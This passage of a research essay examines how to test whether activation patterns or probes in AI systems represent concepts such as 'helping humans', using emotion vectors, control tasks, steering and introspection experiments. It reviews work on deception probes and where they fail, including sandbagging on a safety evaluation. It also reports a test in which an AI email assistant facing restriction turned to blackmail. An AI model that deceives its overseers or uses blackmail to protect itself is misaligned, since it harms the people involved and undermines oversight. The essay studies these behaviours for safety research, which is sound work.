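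In a second version, the user says they feel great, that all their pain is gone, and that they would like some more. Sofroniew and colleagues compared a dose of 1,000 mg with a life-threatening dose of 8,000 mg. Early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, the vector for "terrified" was more active for the higher dose, especially at the colon. The emotional words and the user's cheerful mood were the same at both doses, so neither can explain the difference.

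This test rules out correlates that depend on wording, length or topic, but not danger, which rises with the dose just as terror should. To separate danger from terror, the researchers would need a dangerous situation that isn't frightening or a harmless one that is frightening.

The designers could write a similar sentence for helping, such as "Ben's doctor allows him two painkillers a day, he has already taken X, and Ana brings him the one he asks for." Ana is helping Ben if X is 1 but not if X is 6. Patterns for obeying, pleasing and handing things over should respond equally to both versions. A pattern for safety would still respond differently to them, so the designers would need a second sentence that involves no danger. For example, Ben needs a 10 mm spanner and Ana hands him one that is either 10 mm or 14 mm.

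Negation tests whether the pattern responds to a word or to what the sentence means. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who were feeling an emotion with users who were not. At the emotion word, early layers responded similarly to both, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had dropped to near zero. The same vector can therefore look like a word detector or a concept detector depending on which layer the researchers read. For helping, the designers could use "Ana didn't help Ben". A near-zero response would show that the pattern isn't just tracking the word "help", but it could still be tracking gratitude, since Ben has nothing to thank Ana for.

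Researchers could also swap the roles in a sentence. "A robot pulls a man out of a ditch" and "A man pulls a robot out of a ditch" use the same words, but a human receives help only in the first. Sofroniew and colleagues ran a similar test with 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions. When the text later referred back to one person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

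### Does it work on unfamiliar kinds of help?

Designers who found their pattern in scenes of people carrying shopping could test it on people fixing code. If it fails, it probably represents something about shopping. Probes often fail such tests. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studied probes that predict how well language learners write. On new collections of texts, their scores fell by 37.9%, and their lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper attributes this to correlates such as topic and language. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also notes that probes seem to learn accidental correlations. It proposes having a language model examine the main components of the activations and keep those that seem to reflect the behaviour rather than surface patterns.

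More varied training data sometimes fixes the problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) reports that deception probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become unreliable when the style of the text changes. After training on several styles, the probes had an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles left out of training.

A probe's failure on new kinds of statement doesn't prove that the model lacks the general concept. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate truth probe in Llama 3.3 70B on each of five kinds of statement, such as facts, logical inferences and events in fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and also did well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the user had asked it to play a dishonest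 person and so expected false statements. A probe trained on all the data together did well in all of these cases.

Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and narrow directions for truth, and that the first probes had missed the most general ones. That fits their results, but the final probe was trained on every kind of case, so its score is not evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar kinds. A probe could also succeed by adding together several narrow directions. A probe for helping, for example, could combine rescuing, teaching and lending, which is the mixture designers were trying to avoid. A better check would be to train on all kinds of help except one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each kind.

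A pattern can also pass because the new domain contains the same correlate. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that began a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The paper concedes that the probe may have learned the prompt template. Similarly, people say thank you when someone carries their shopping and when someone fixes their code, so a pattern that tracks gratitude would pass the designers' test.

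Researchers can also vary the wording of prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and built a direction from each of the 36 combinations. Directions built from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those built from different combinations but identical tasks had a similarity of 0.37. All the wordings shared 27.3% of the variance in the directions. A researcher who used one wording and checked it on new tasks would have thought the direction almost perfectly stable.

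### What activates the pattern most?

All these tests require someone to think of the correlate first. To find correlates nobody has thought of, researchers can run the model on a large collection of ordinary documents and read the passages that activate the pattern most strongly. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with their story-based vectors and found that the top passages illustrated the emotion each vector was meant to represent.

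Hollowell repeated the exercise in Gemma with 47,274 documents. Most of the top passages matched their emotions, but the vectors for "desperate" and "surprised" often responded to words such as "don't" and "couldn't", and both responded strongly to a patent for a combustion engine. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages. Hollowell found that the vectors for different kinds of fear behaved like a single detector of racing hearts, possibly because of clichés in the stories.

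Such results need a baseline. Hollowell found that about half of the vectors peaked on uninformative tokens, but the figure for random directions was even higher, at 66%.

Reading the top passages can expose a feature peculiar to the training examples, because natural text is unlikely to share it. It is much worse at exposing features that usually accompany the concept in natural text. If gratitude and helping are both present or both absent in 98% of passages, 20 random passages have only a 33% chance of including one where they differ. The top passages aren't random, but there is no particular reason to expect more such cases among them.

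One probe passed an ordinary accuracy test but failed this one. The vectors from the stories didn't track anyone's lasting mood, so Sofroniew and colleagues looked separately for a pattern that represents a character's emotional state even while the character is talking about something else. They generated dialogues that each began with a description of how a character felt, then trained a logistic probe on the activations during that character's turns to distinguish 15 emotions. They held out 10% of the dialogues for testing, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

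| What the character did with the emotion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed it naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid it | 76.0% |
| Didn't express it, on a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Didn't express it, while writing a story | 76.0% |
| Didn't express it, while discussing other people | 82.6% |

Even the lowest figure is almost six times chance, and in that case the emotion had no bearing on the conversation. Many researchers would have reported that Claude has lasting moods, or at least that it tracks other people's.

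But when Sofroniew and colleagues ran the probe on natural documents, its activations were very low overall, and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues would have had the same quirks because they came from the same prompts. A lasting emotional state might still exist in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model might look up the earlier description when it needs it. The high accuracy didn't support any of these possibilities.

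Hollowell later found that each of the 171 story-based vectors in Gemma was more active on its own stories than on natural text, by at least 1.01 standard deviations and typically by about two. So they pass this test, which the dialogue probe failed, but a vector could respond strongly to its own stories without representing the right emotion.

### Labels that mean nothing

A flexible enough probe can learn a task from its labels even if the model doesn't represent the property being probed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since these labels meant nothing, a probe could learn them only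 by memorising words.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network did nearly as well on the meaningless control task, so its high score revealed little about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is too unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is pure memorisation.

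A control with random labels can't exclude correlates. A linear probe for gratitude would pass it, because gratitude is in the activations. But a newer version of the control can exclude a correlate that the researchers name in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it to check that its probes weren't just detecting how far a model had got through its reasoning. It shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but otherwise made the labels random. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

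The designers could do the same with thanks. Suppose 90 out of 100 scenes with thanks show somebody helping, and so do 20 out of 100 scenes without thanks. A probe that reads only thanks will label every scene with thanks as helping and every other scene as not helping, and be right 85% of the time. If the designers shuffle the labels within each group and retrain the probe, it will still score 85%. A probe that reads helping could score 100% on the real labels but only about 85% on new scenes with shuffled labels. The gap between the two scores shows how much the probe has learned beyond thanks.

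This control works less well for a difference-in-means vector computed from a separate set of examples, since that vector is never trained on the test labels. Noël instead built directions that carried no information about testing and measured how well they separated the usual test data. These directions reproduced a substantial part of each published score because the two groups of prompts also differed in form.

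### A test plan for "helping humans"

The designers should choose one candidate vector and define what counts as active before they run any tests. If they refit the vector for each kind of scene, they might get very different results from vectors that all look perfect on familiar scenes, as Jayabahu did. People who had no part in the original examples should write the new scenes, several for each row below.

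| Rival | Scene | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|
| The word "help" | Somebody reads out "Ana didn't help Ben" | Inactive |
| Thanks | Ana grits Ben's steps and he never finds out | Active |
| Help or thanks | Ben thanks Ana for a compliment | Inactive |
| Pleasantness | Ana cleans a deep cut while Ben swears at her | Active |
| Obeying or pleasing | Ana brings Ben his seventh painkiller, as he asked | Inactive |
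| Appearing to help | Ana drops Ben's bag once the neighbours have gone | Inactive |
| Benefit without a helper | The broken lift starts working as Ben arrives | Inactive |
| Any rescue involving a human | A man pulls a robot out of a ditch | Inactive |
| Familiar settings | Somebody repairs a stranger's boat in a cartoon | Active |

For each scene, researchers should use separate questions or probes to check that the system has understood what happened. If the system doesn't know that a seventh painkiller is a dangerous dose, a pattern that is active while Ana brings it may still correctly represent helping. Researchers should then run the system on a large amount of ordinary video and compare what activates the pattern most with what most activates random directions. They should add any unexpected theme to the table as a new row.

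If the pattern consistently fails one of the tests, the designers should reject it or look for a better one. Each failure also narrows down what the pattern represents. With a brain-like AGI, they would have to repeat the tests as it learned.

A pattern that passed every row could still represent a rival concept that nobody had thought of, because the rival rarely differs from helping in ordinary video. The rival might also differ only in situations that nobody can stage yet, such as a machine that makes people content by altering what they want. The expected readings are the designers' judgements, so if they are wrong about whether the seventh painkiller is help, the tests will favour a pattern that is wrong in the same way. A pattern can also be active in exactly the right scenes without affecting what the system does, and designers can check for an effect only by changing the pattern.

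The plan also doesn't answer part of Byrnes's original objection. Every scene in the table is a recording, a simulation or a text, so a pattern for "help in a video or a story" would pass every test. To rule out that pattern, the designers would have to let the system watch people help each other in the real world, where they can't stage hundreds of matched scenes or run the same one twice.

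## What does changing the pattern show?

A system may not use all the information in its activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found an example in OLMo 3 32B, a language model with public training stages. They altered the model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Early in training, a linear probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 11.1% of the time, which is chance.

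It would be risky to attach value to a pattern that nothing in the system uses. Training puts no pressure on such a pattern to stay accurate, so its link with helping may be a by-product that breaks in new situations. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how philosophers and scientists use the word "representation", suggests that information may not count as a representation if other parts of the system don't receive it.

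### Adding, removing and swapping

Researchers can add, remove or swap a pattern to check whether a system uses it. In the formulas below, h is the activations, v is the concept vector scaled to a length of 1, and h · v is how much of the concept the activations contain. In the example, h = (10, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so h · v = 6 + 4 = 10. For the swap, g is the activations on another input, with g · v = 5.

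| Change | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the vector with strength α = 5 | h′ = h + αv | (13, 9) |
| Remove it | h′ = h − (h · v) v | (4, −3) |
| Swap in the amount from the other input | h′ = h + (g · v − h · v) v | (7, 1) |

Researchers can replace one concept with another, such as spider with ant, by removing the first concept's vector and adding the same amount of the second's.

Adding the pattern tests whether it can produce an effect, and removing it tests whether the system needs it. Even if removal changes nothing, the system may still use the pattern, because a second copy or a backup may take over. Removal also sets the amount of the pattern to zero, which may not be the usual amount in scenes without help. A swap instead uses an amount that occurred naturally.

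Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, judge such changes by completeness (fully changing the intended property) and selectivity (leaving other properties alone). *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2025) found a tradeoff between the two in every method it tested. Designers who remove enough to be sure that no helping is left will probably remove some gratitude as well.

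### Steering what a model prefers

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors they had averaged from stories affect what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They wrote 64 activities and had the model choose between the two in every pair, in both orders, which took 4,032 questions. Then they turned the choices into Elo scores. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which beating a strong opponent raises a player's score more than beating a weak one. On the usual chess scale, the chance that A beats B is

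P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

The researchers also measured how active each vector was while the model read about each activity. This measure correlated with the activities' Elo scores at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". But the model might have formed its preferences without using these vectors. So the researchers added each of 35 vectors in turn to the model's activations at the tokens describing half of the activities, scaled to half the length of a typical activation. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo of those activities by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Between two activities that started with equal Elo scores, the model would now choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful"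 and 15% with "hostile".

The correlation measured beforehand from each vector's activity in the unaltered model was a good guide to the steering effect of adding that vector. Across the 35 vectors, this earlier measure and the size of the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85.

This is good evidence that the vectors contain something the model uses, but weaker evidence that each one represents its own emotion. Suppose every vector is a mixture of pleasantness and something specific, and only the pleasantness affects choices. Vectors with more pleasantness would then follow the model's preferences more closely and also change them more, so the correlation could still be 0.85. A vector for helping might raise Elo scores for the same reason. The direction of the effect may also depend on the model, since Hong found the opposite in Llama.

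### Harmful, or only refused?

A better test uses a task where the concept and its correlate should have opposite effects. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) built such a task for harmfulness in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, so a vector made by comparing harmful and harmless requests might represent either harm or the upcoming refusal.

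The researchers recorded activations in three small chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed marker between the request and the reply. Without the marker, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

They then looked at requests where harm and refusal come apart, namely harmful ones that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these mostly resembled those for other requests that were equally harmful or harmless. At the end of the marker, they mostly resembled those for other requests that got the same response. So the researchers took a difference in means at each place:

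harmfulness vector = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests (end of request)

refusal vector = average for refused requests − average for accepted requests (end of marker)

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness vector and the refusal vector was only about 0.1. Yet adding either vector could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, at the best layer for each, adding the harmfulness vector produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal vector produced them 100% of the time. These results alone might have led the researchers to conclude that the two vectors did the same thing.

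To separate them, they added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer was now "No", which sounds like a refusal.

| Request | Change | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness | No | Moves towards "Certainly" |
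| Harmless | Add refusal | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness | Certainly | Moves towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal | Certainly | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The harmfulness vector made the models refuse in the ordinary task but say "Certainly" in this one, so it can't simply push them towards yes or no. Its effects are consistent with the models judging the request to be more harmful. The refusal vector seems to push the models towards words that sound like a refusal.

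The experiment separates harmfulness only from refusal, so a vector for "illegal" or "disapproved of" might pass the same test. In the other two models, the harmfulness vector also produced far fewer refusals than the refusal vector did.

Designers could use the same method to separate helping from thanks by asking a question to which the two concepts imply opposite answers. Suppose Ana walks past Ben's house, and the question is whether Ben still owes her a thank-you. Adding a vector for helping should move the answer towards "yes", while adding one for thanks should leave it at "no", because Ben would already have thanked her.

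### Can a model name what researchers added?

Lindsey tested whether Claude models can report on their own activations. He told them that he might inject a thought, added a concept vector in some trials, and asked whether they detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept, about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing added, it never reported an injection.

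The vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias toward "yes" as an explanation. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", which is encouraging for a concept like helping.

Noticing an injection and naming it seem to be different abilities. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied both in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some features respond to many kinds of added vector and suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming depends on largely separate processes in later layers. A version of the model trained only to predict text reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one (about 40%), so the ability to tell the difference comes from later training.

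The same study tested whether detection depends on a single direction by swapping the components along that direction between concepts the model usually detected and concepts it usually missed. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0% for the first group and rose from 8.8% to 34.2% for the second. The direction is therefore only part of the explanation, since otherwise the two groups' detection rates should have swapped completely.

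A model's report that a vector was injected is weak evidence of what the vector represents. Large enough random vectors also made Opus 4.1 report an injection in 9 of 100 trials. Naming the injected concept is more relevant, but adding a vector for a word can simply make the model more likely to say that word.

Hahami and colleagues were also more sceptical about whether models notice injections. In Llama 3.1 8B, detection accuracy reached 97.3%, but the same injections increased the model's tendency to say "yes" by just as much when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. A general shift towards "yes" therefore explained the whole result. That shift couldn't explain another result, in which the model picked out the injected sentence from ten with up to 88% accuracy.

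Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that locating an injection may not require much self-knowledge either. Their probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model that finds it may still be unable to report on its other internal processes.

Asking the system what has been added is still an easy check. If designers inject their vector for helping and the system keeps reporting gratitude, they should recheck their examples.

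### When an effect misleads

Adding a correlate's vector can also produce the concept. If we add gratitude to the activations while the model writes a story, the model may include somebody who has done the character a favour, because that is usually why people are grateful. A mixed vector may produce the concept even more strongly. The vector from the earlier example, which combined helping with 0.7 of a smile, would produce plenty of helping because helping is its largest part. A steering score like the one in *AxBench* wouldn't penalise the extra smiles.

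Adding a large vector can also push a model into states that never occur naturally. When Lindsey added the vector for "dust" too strongly, the model's output described perceiving a speck of dust, and even stronger additions often produced garbled text. In Rubin and colleagues' main comparison, the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. Designers should therefore add only amounts that occur in ordinary scenes, and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

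Even a swap that uses natural amounts can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed why with a toy network that takes in a number x and outputs the same number. It has three units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit alone produces the output. The first also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

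Now suppose researchers swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, replacing the amount in an input of 1 with the amount from an input of 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit hasn't changed. The swap used information from the first unit, which normally doesn't affect the output, to switch on the second. This can make it look as if the researchers have found where the network keeps x when they haven't.

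This also happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model completed sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and the researchers looked for the direction that records which name came first. Swapping along one direction inside an intermediate layer removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. When they kept only the part of the direction that later layers could read, the figure fell to 13.5%. Replacing all of that layer's activations should have had at least as large an effect, but it slightly strengthened that preference.

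A direction in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, passed the same check. Swapping along it removed 140.7% of the preference, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. Swapping along only the readable part still removed 127.5%. Designers can therefore repeat the swap without the part that nothing reads and see whether the effect survives. If they skipped this check and attached value to a direction like the one in the toy network, anything that happened to activate the dormant unit would count as help.

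### What counts as representing "helping humans"?

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for a pattern to count as representing a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

The last criterion rules out patterns that can never be wrong, like the symbol in Fodor's example of the horse and the cow. *Use and usability* gives a hypothetical case in which the fusiform face area responds the same way to faces and to objects that look like faces. If the region's task is to find faces, responding to those objects is a mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar mistake in a neural network, which treats two different inputs as the same and then gives the wrong answer.

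A world model's task is prediction. Suppose a flatterer offers to look after Ben's wallet, and the system's pattern for helping becomes active. If the system then wrongly predicts that the flatterer will give the wallet back, the pattern has misrepresented him. If designers lower the pattern's activity to its level in a scene without help, the prediction should improve.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, against Harding, that misrepresentation doesn't belong among the criteria for representation, and that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general. But the tie to a task is a useful warning to designers that a system might use a pattern when it predicts stories and ignore it when it makes plans.

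Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which a pattern can meet to some degree. Their criteria are for patterns that represent whether a sentence is true, but most of them carry over to helping:

| Criterion | What it would mean for "helping humans" |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (Harding's information) | The pattern is active in clear cases of help and inactive in clear cases without it |
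| Coherence | "Ana helped Ben" and "Ben got help from Ana" give the same reading, and "Ana didn't help Ben" gives a different one |
| Uniformity | One direction works for carrying shopping, fixing code and rescuing people |
| Use | Changing the pattern changes what the system expects people to do |
| Misrepresentation (Harding only) | When flattery activates the pattern, the system makes wrong predictions, and correcting the pattern improves them |

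A pattern can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier tested probes for truth that were over 80% accurate on common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% when they included statements with "not". They regard uniformity as partly a convenience for researchers, but Byrnes's plan depends on it.

### What should the system now expect to happen?

Use is the hardest criterion to test. If researchers change a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are". Beliefs affect a model's output less directly. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's activations so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model uses the changed pattern as a belief, it might recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

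Changing the pattern for "helping humans" should change what the world model predicts. Suppose the designers stop a clip just as Ana picks up Ben's bag, when she might be carrying it for him or stealing it. They set the pattern to the level it has in a clear case of helping and let the model predict the rest. If the pattern represents helping, the model should assign a higher probability to Ana taking the bag to Ben's door.

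A pattern for pleasing or obeying might produce the same prediction, so the designers also need situations in which the rivals lead to different acts:

| Situation | More helping | More pleasing | More obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for a seventh painkiller | Ana refuses | Ana brings it | Ana brings it |
| Ben's steps are icy and he is asleep | Ana grits them | Ana walks past | Ana walks past |
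| Ben has said he wants no present, but would love one | No clear change | Ana buys one | Ana doesn't buy one |

Designers should also check what stays the same. More helping shouldn't change how heavy the bag looks or whether it is raining. It should change Ben's reaction only if he finds out what Ana did. The system may also get the roles wrong and predict that Ben will help Ana, because the vector alone may not specify who is helping. In a language model, designers could add the vector only to the words about Ana, much as Sofroniew and colleagues steered only some of the activities. In a brain-like AGI, they would have to find the part of the activity that represents her.

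Nobody has run this test on a system that learned about people from video. The closest evidence is that mice froze when researchers activated a tagged memory, which shows that a pattern can affect behaviour without any words. With a brain-like AGI, designers could run the test on a saved copy. They would have to check what the system predicts as well as how it describes those events, since Claude seemed to represent the word "python" separately from the properties of Python code. If the system starts to describe Ana as helping but still predicts that she will run off with the bag, they have probably changed only the label.

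## Does a concept learned from others' conduct cover the AI's own?

In most of the scenes shown to the system so far, Ana helps Ben. If the designers find the right pattern for this helping and give it a high valence, the AI might value people helping each other without caring whether it helps anyone itself. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem, and his usual example is deception. The designers can easily find a video in which Alice deceives Bob and label it "deception", but they want the AI to dislike deceiving others itself.

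### Why it matters who is deceiving

An AI can think, without contradicting itself, that it's bad for Alice to deceive Bob but good for itself to deceive Bob. One reader asked Byrnes whether an AI that understood deception in others, and knew that it resembled them, would conclude that its own deception was bad. Byrnes replied that this would require a change in what the AI wants, which understanding alone doesn't produce. Someone can think it's good for spiders to eat flies, and even imagine being a spider, without wanting to eat flies. He expects people to extend their judgments of others to themselves because of their social instincts, and he doesn't expect an AI to do so unless it has something similar.

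Disapproving of deception in general wouldn't be enough either. Suppose a system gives every act of deception a value of −10, whoever commits it. Telling one lie that prevents three others changes the total from −30 to −10, so the system would tell it. It might also interfere whenever it saw one stranger mislead another. Byrnes wants the AI to treat its own deception as very bad and not to care about deception between bystanders. He admits that people who focus too much on their own role compete for credit and dodge blame, but he still wants early AGIs to think this way, because a system that minds causing harm more than it minds harm happening will tend to do nothing when it is unsure.

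"Human flourishing" mostly avoids the problem because it describes a state of the world, and it matters little who brings that state about. The designers can look for this concept while the AI passively watches videos. "I am being helpful" is about the AI itself, so videos of other people don't show it.

"Helping humans" could mean help from anyone or only help from the system. If the designers attach value to the general concept, the system will count Ana's help as well as its own, and it might mislead its supervisor if doing so got more people helped elsewhere. If the designers want the system to care about being helpful to the person it works for, they need the first-person concept.

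### Recording sincerity

To evoke the concept "I am being helpful", the designers would have to record the AI's activations while it is sincerely being helpful. They can't tell from its behaviour when that is, because an AI that wants people to trust it will do the same things.

Suppose one unit is active when the AI means to help and another when it wants approval. The designers record 100 helpful acts, average the recordings, and subtract a baseline in which both units are at zero. If the AI meant to help in 60 cases and wanted approval in the other 40, the vector is (0.6, 0.4), whose cosine with sincere helping, (1, 0), is 0.83. If it wanted approval every time, the vector is (0, 1) and the cosine is 0. The second set of recordings would be more consistent than the first, so collecting more of them wouldn't expose the mistake.

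### The speaker and the other person

Whether this is a serious problem depends on how a system represents the same property in itself and in others. Sofroniew and colleagues studied this for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with each speaker's emotion chosen at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For each speaker's emotion, they built one set of vectors for the human's turns and another for the assistant's turns, making four sets in all.

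The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. The vectors for the listener's emotion also matched. But for the same emotion, the speaker's vector and the listener's were nearly perpendicular. When the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they got almost the same vectors, so Claude doesn't seem to have a special set for itself.

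It helps designers that the present-speaker vectors cover the assistant and can be built from other characters' words. The earlier vectors, from third-person stories about people, were also closer to the present-speaker set. On stories that implied an emotion without naming it, the two sets' scores shared about two thirds of their variance.

The story vectors also responded to the assistant's own situation. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that the executive who is about to restrict it is having an affair. The researchers wrote six versions of the prompt and ran each 50 times. Before the assistant began its reasoning, the "desperate" vector already tended to be more active, and the "calm" vector less active, on the versions that most often led to misconduct such as blackmail. Six prompts is a small sample for a correlation, but the concept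 evidently applied to an AI even though it was drawn from stories about tenants and cooks.

A brain-like AGI might work differently. A language model predicts every character's words in the same way, so "present speaker" may mean whoever's words it is currently producing. An AGI watching a video of Alice isn't producing her words, so it may represent her as the other person throughout. If its two sets of vectors are also perpendicular, a deception vector built from videos would barely respond to the AGI's own lies.

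### Can a probe recognise a model's own lies?

Researchers have tested the first-person case most thoroughly with deception probes, which are meant to detect from a model's activations whether it is deceiving someone. In the best-known method, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) presented each factual statement as the model's own words twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once a deceptive one, and trained a logistic probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would have to rely on the model's intention rather than on whether the statement turned out to be true.

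The probe worked well on more realistic deception, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as one in which a model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2%. The probes also often flag fiction and role-play.

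Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied the recipe to ten sets of deceptive and honest responses from Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it has learned, the AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score on the worst set to 0.697. Using the best instructions for each set raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked those instructions after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, scored only 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that there are several kinds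 of deception and that developers should train a probe for the kind they are worried about.

They also argue that the instructions matter so much because the probes detect an intention to deceive. But a model given different instructions may represent that difference whether or not it intends to deceive.

### Playing a liar

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers have any examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A model told to play a deceptive character may just be following an instruction. A prompt meant to make a model lie may also change what it believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

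A model can deceive by habit. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes. Designers could test an AI's helpful behaviour in a similar way. If it keeps offering a glass of water to someone who has just said they aren't thirsty, its offers are probably a habit too.

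von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They asked three models factual questions, first as an ordinary assistant and then as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks a film crew staged the Moon landing. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it.

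A probe can score well on this first test by recognising the character's prompt, so in a second test the researchers put both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. In a third test, the true answer disobeyed the user's instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model gives either 13 in round brackets or 11 in square ones. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

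| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first probe in the table follows Goldowsky-Dill's recipe. In its training data, a true statement complies with the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to be dishonest, so the probe could have learned to detect obedience instead of honesty. The last probe is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data includes cases where the model is told to answer falsely, which breaks the link between truth and obedience. Its perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising, but the training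 also helped with the characters.

There are probably other correlates, though. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Even a perfect score would show only that a probe can detect statements the assistant would normally reject, not that it can detect an attempt to mislead someone, which might use only true statements.

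Designers looking for helpfulness would face the same difficulty. If they told the AI to be helpful in half of the examples and unhelpful in the other half, it would be following instructions in both. The resulting vector might represent the instruction or a helpful character, and have little to do with how the AI behaves without such instructions.

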